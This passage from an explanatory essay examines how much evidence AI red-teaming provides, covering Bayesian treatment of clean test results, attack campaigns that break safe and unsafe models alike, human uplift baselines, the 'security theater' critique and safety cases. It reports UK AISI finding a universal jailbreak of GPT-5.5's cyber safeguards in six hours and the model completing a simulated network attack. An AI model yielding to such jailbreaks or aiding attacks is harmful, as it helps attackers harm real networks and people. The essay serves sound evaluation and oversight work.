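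The amount of evidence needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. A clean result then has to reduce those odds to 1 to 100. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, but about 92,000 at a rate of 0.01%.

The 0.77 figure makes the test look weak partly because the two models being compared are so similar. Kaur compares a harm rate with half that rate because developers most often claim improvements of about that size. If the two models' harm rates were instead 1% and 0.05%, a clean result on the same 520 prompts would reduce the odds that the tested model is the worse one by a factor of about 140. A clean AdvBench result is therefore poor evidence that a developer has halved an already low harm rate, but good evidence against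 a rate as high as 1%.

The calculation also shows that finding no failures can be more informative than finding one. On 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times. A single failure proves that the model can fail, but it should also make testers more confident that the model has the lower rate. Finding no failures is even stronger evidence of the lower rate, about 1.4 times as strong on Kaur's scale. With 520 prompts, a single failure is the more informative result only when the worse model's harm rate is below about 0.13%.

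### Attacks that work on everything

Kaur applies the same reasoning to campaigns in which testers adapt their attacks. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, where a "safe" model may sometimes fail but poses an acceptable risk. A safe model is then nine times as likely as an unsafe one to survive the campaign, so a single clean campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. Testers would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model fails on 0.05% of prompts rather than 0.1%.

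Now suppose the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. This could happen if the judge counted any mention of chemistry as a failure. A break is then equally likely for both kinds of model, as is a clean result, so the likelihood ratio is 1 in either case. The testers can report a high attack success rate, but it doesn't help them tell whether the model is safe. A team too weak to break any model has the same problem, although its results look much better for the developer.

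A clean result also provides little evidence of safety if the campaign breaks unsafe models only slightly more often than safe ones. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five independent clean results provide less evidence than one clean result from a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real teams.

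This is one reason the six hours in UK AISI's test matter. The institute had broken every system it tested, so its success against GPT-5.5 doesn't do much to distinguish that system from the others. The time its experts needed might distinguish it better, if they worked in similar conditions each time.

### What the calculation assumes

Kaur's calculation, like the zero-failure formula, assumes independent trials. The card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, shows how related responses can make a result hard to interpret. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and collected five responses to each, 1,640 in all. Four prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal, and for one of the four, about half the responses were harmful. Anthropic didn't report the total number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate how often a user would get one.

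The harm rates are assumptions too, because developers publish few reliable ones. For expert campaigns, someone would have to estimate how often the team breaks unsafe models and how often it breaks acceptable ones. A positive control helps with the first estimate, but the second is harder because it requires models that everyone accepts are safe enough. Kaur also acknowledges that adaptive attackers might find rare failures much more efficiently than the formula allows, which would extend the range of harms that testing can rule out.

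In a preliminary review of nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. The paper is a single-author preprint, so other researchers would need to repeat the review before anyone relied on its claims about current practice. The central formula is much less risky to use because it is elementary probability, and a reader can check the figures with a calculator.

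### What people can do without the model

None of these calculations shows whether a harmful answer would help anyone. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise red-team reports for rarely including a comparison with what motivated people could do using ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Testers usually stop once harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could act on it.

Suppose a jailbroken model explains how to carry out a fraud. If 10% of people can commit the fraud with a search engine and 11% can with the model, the jailbreak adds very little. If the model raises the figure to 50%, the jailbreak is a serious problem. The tester's report might contain the same conversation in both cases.

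Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a test of the model alone to the two groups of an ordinary uplift study, to show whether the people with the model added anything to its work or only passed it on. They measure harmful uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it, which gives values of 1.1 and 5 in the fraud example.

This ratio is easy to understand but can be unstable. If none of ten people succeed without the model and one of ten succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, though the one success could easily be luck. Vaccaro and colleagues say an infinite ratio calls for the closest scrutiny, because the model may have made a harmful task possible for someone who couldn't do it before. They also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would be a safety concern. They think the existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI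 and Meta have problems such as small samples and missing comparison groups.

UK AISI's other work on GPT-5.5 provides part of the comparison. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. These figures compare the model working alone with an estimate for a person, and don't include people using the model. The network also had no active defenders. Still, the result suggests that a jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards could give an attacker more help than a search engine would.

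Developers can't run a large human trial for every new version, since such trials can take months and nobody can ethically ask volunteers to carry out a real attack. Testing whether a safeguard works doesn't require a trial. If a developer says that its model refuses a certain kind of request, one jailbreak is enough to show an exception. But the comparison a trial provides is essential when the developer or its critics make claims about how much danger that exception creates.

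A baseline can also reveal harm that red-teaming misses. Someone might get substantial help from 50 answers that are each permitted and harmless on their own. Testers looking for forbidden answers would find none, while a trial could show that people with the model did much better than people without it.

### The charge of "security theater"

"Security theatre" means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming, a vaguely defined practice, as a cure for every possible risk comes close to this, and they think such claims do more to calm regulators than to solve a problem. Their criticism is narrower than their paper's reputation might suggest, since they accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private.

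Their six case studies support part of this charge. Testers found problematic behaviour every time, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. The developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were adequate. Developers published examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases and never disclosed the full cost of the exercise. Feffer and colleagues also point out that employees may be reluctant to recommend blocking their own company's product, while outsiders may recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

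That no release was stopped is limited evidence against red-teaming, because a developer that finds a flaw and fixes it has no reason to cancel the model. Six early exercises found through public reports also can't represent everything developers have done since. In all six, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, so it is hard to call the practice empty. Feffer and colleagues themselves call existing tests "necessary but perhaps insufficient".

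*Security practices in AI development* (2025) extends the charge to the way companies talk about safety. On this account, a company acknowledges a concern and then cites red-teaming as proof that it is already addressing the problem. People affected by the model can't ask for a missing test because they don't know which tests the company ran. This criticism applies quite well to reports that give only the number of testers and languages, but poorly to UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, since OpenAI published an embarrassing result and admitted that the institute hadn't verified the final safeguards.

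Developers reply that they never regarded red-teaming as sufficient. Ahmad and colleagues, citing Feffer's paper, write that red-teaming alone is "not a panacea" and describe external red-teaming as one tool alongside automated attacks, benchmarks, third-party assessments and research on AI's effects. Chouldechova and colleagues report that Anthropic has called red-teaming a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current red-teaming works, and respond with practical lessons from their own operations. Majumdar and colleagues, who are critical of current practice, also consider red-teaming a small part of a fuller set of tools.

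This reply describes red-teaming convincingly, but the question then becomes how a developer combines red-team results with its other evidence. If outsiders can't see that other evidence, the company can always say that it outweighed a bad red-team result. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, concluded that GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards sufficiently reduced the risks. The public doesn't know how much weight the group gave to the jailbreak or to the missing retest.

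A safety case would make that reasoning easier to check. UK AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It counts the failure of a well-motivated red team as one kind of evidence. In a worked example from May 2025, UK AISI uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguards, then connects that estimate to the risk of releasing the product. A safety case for GPT-5.5 would combine the six-hour figure with other estimates, such as how many people are likely to try and how quickly OpenAI would ban them.

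Developers also need to decide in advance what would count as a bad result. Ahmad and colleagues say that red-teaming should be combined with thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Feffer and colleagues want developers to state the acceptable level of risk before testing starts, and Kaur wants the release criteria put on record beforehand. For example, a developer could promise that if experts find a universal jailbreak in under 20 hours, it will delay the release until the same experts have retested the final system. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to hold GPT-5.5 back until UK AISI received a working version to retest.
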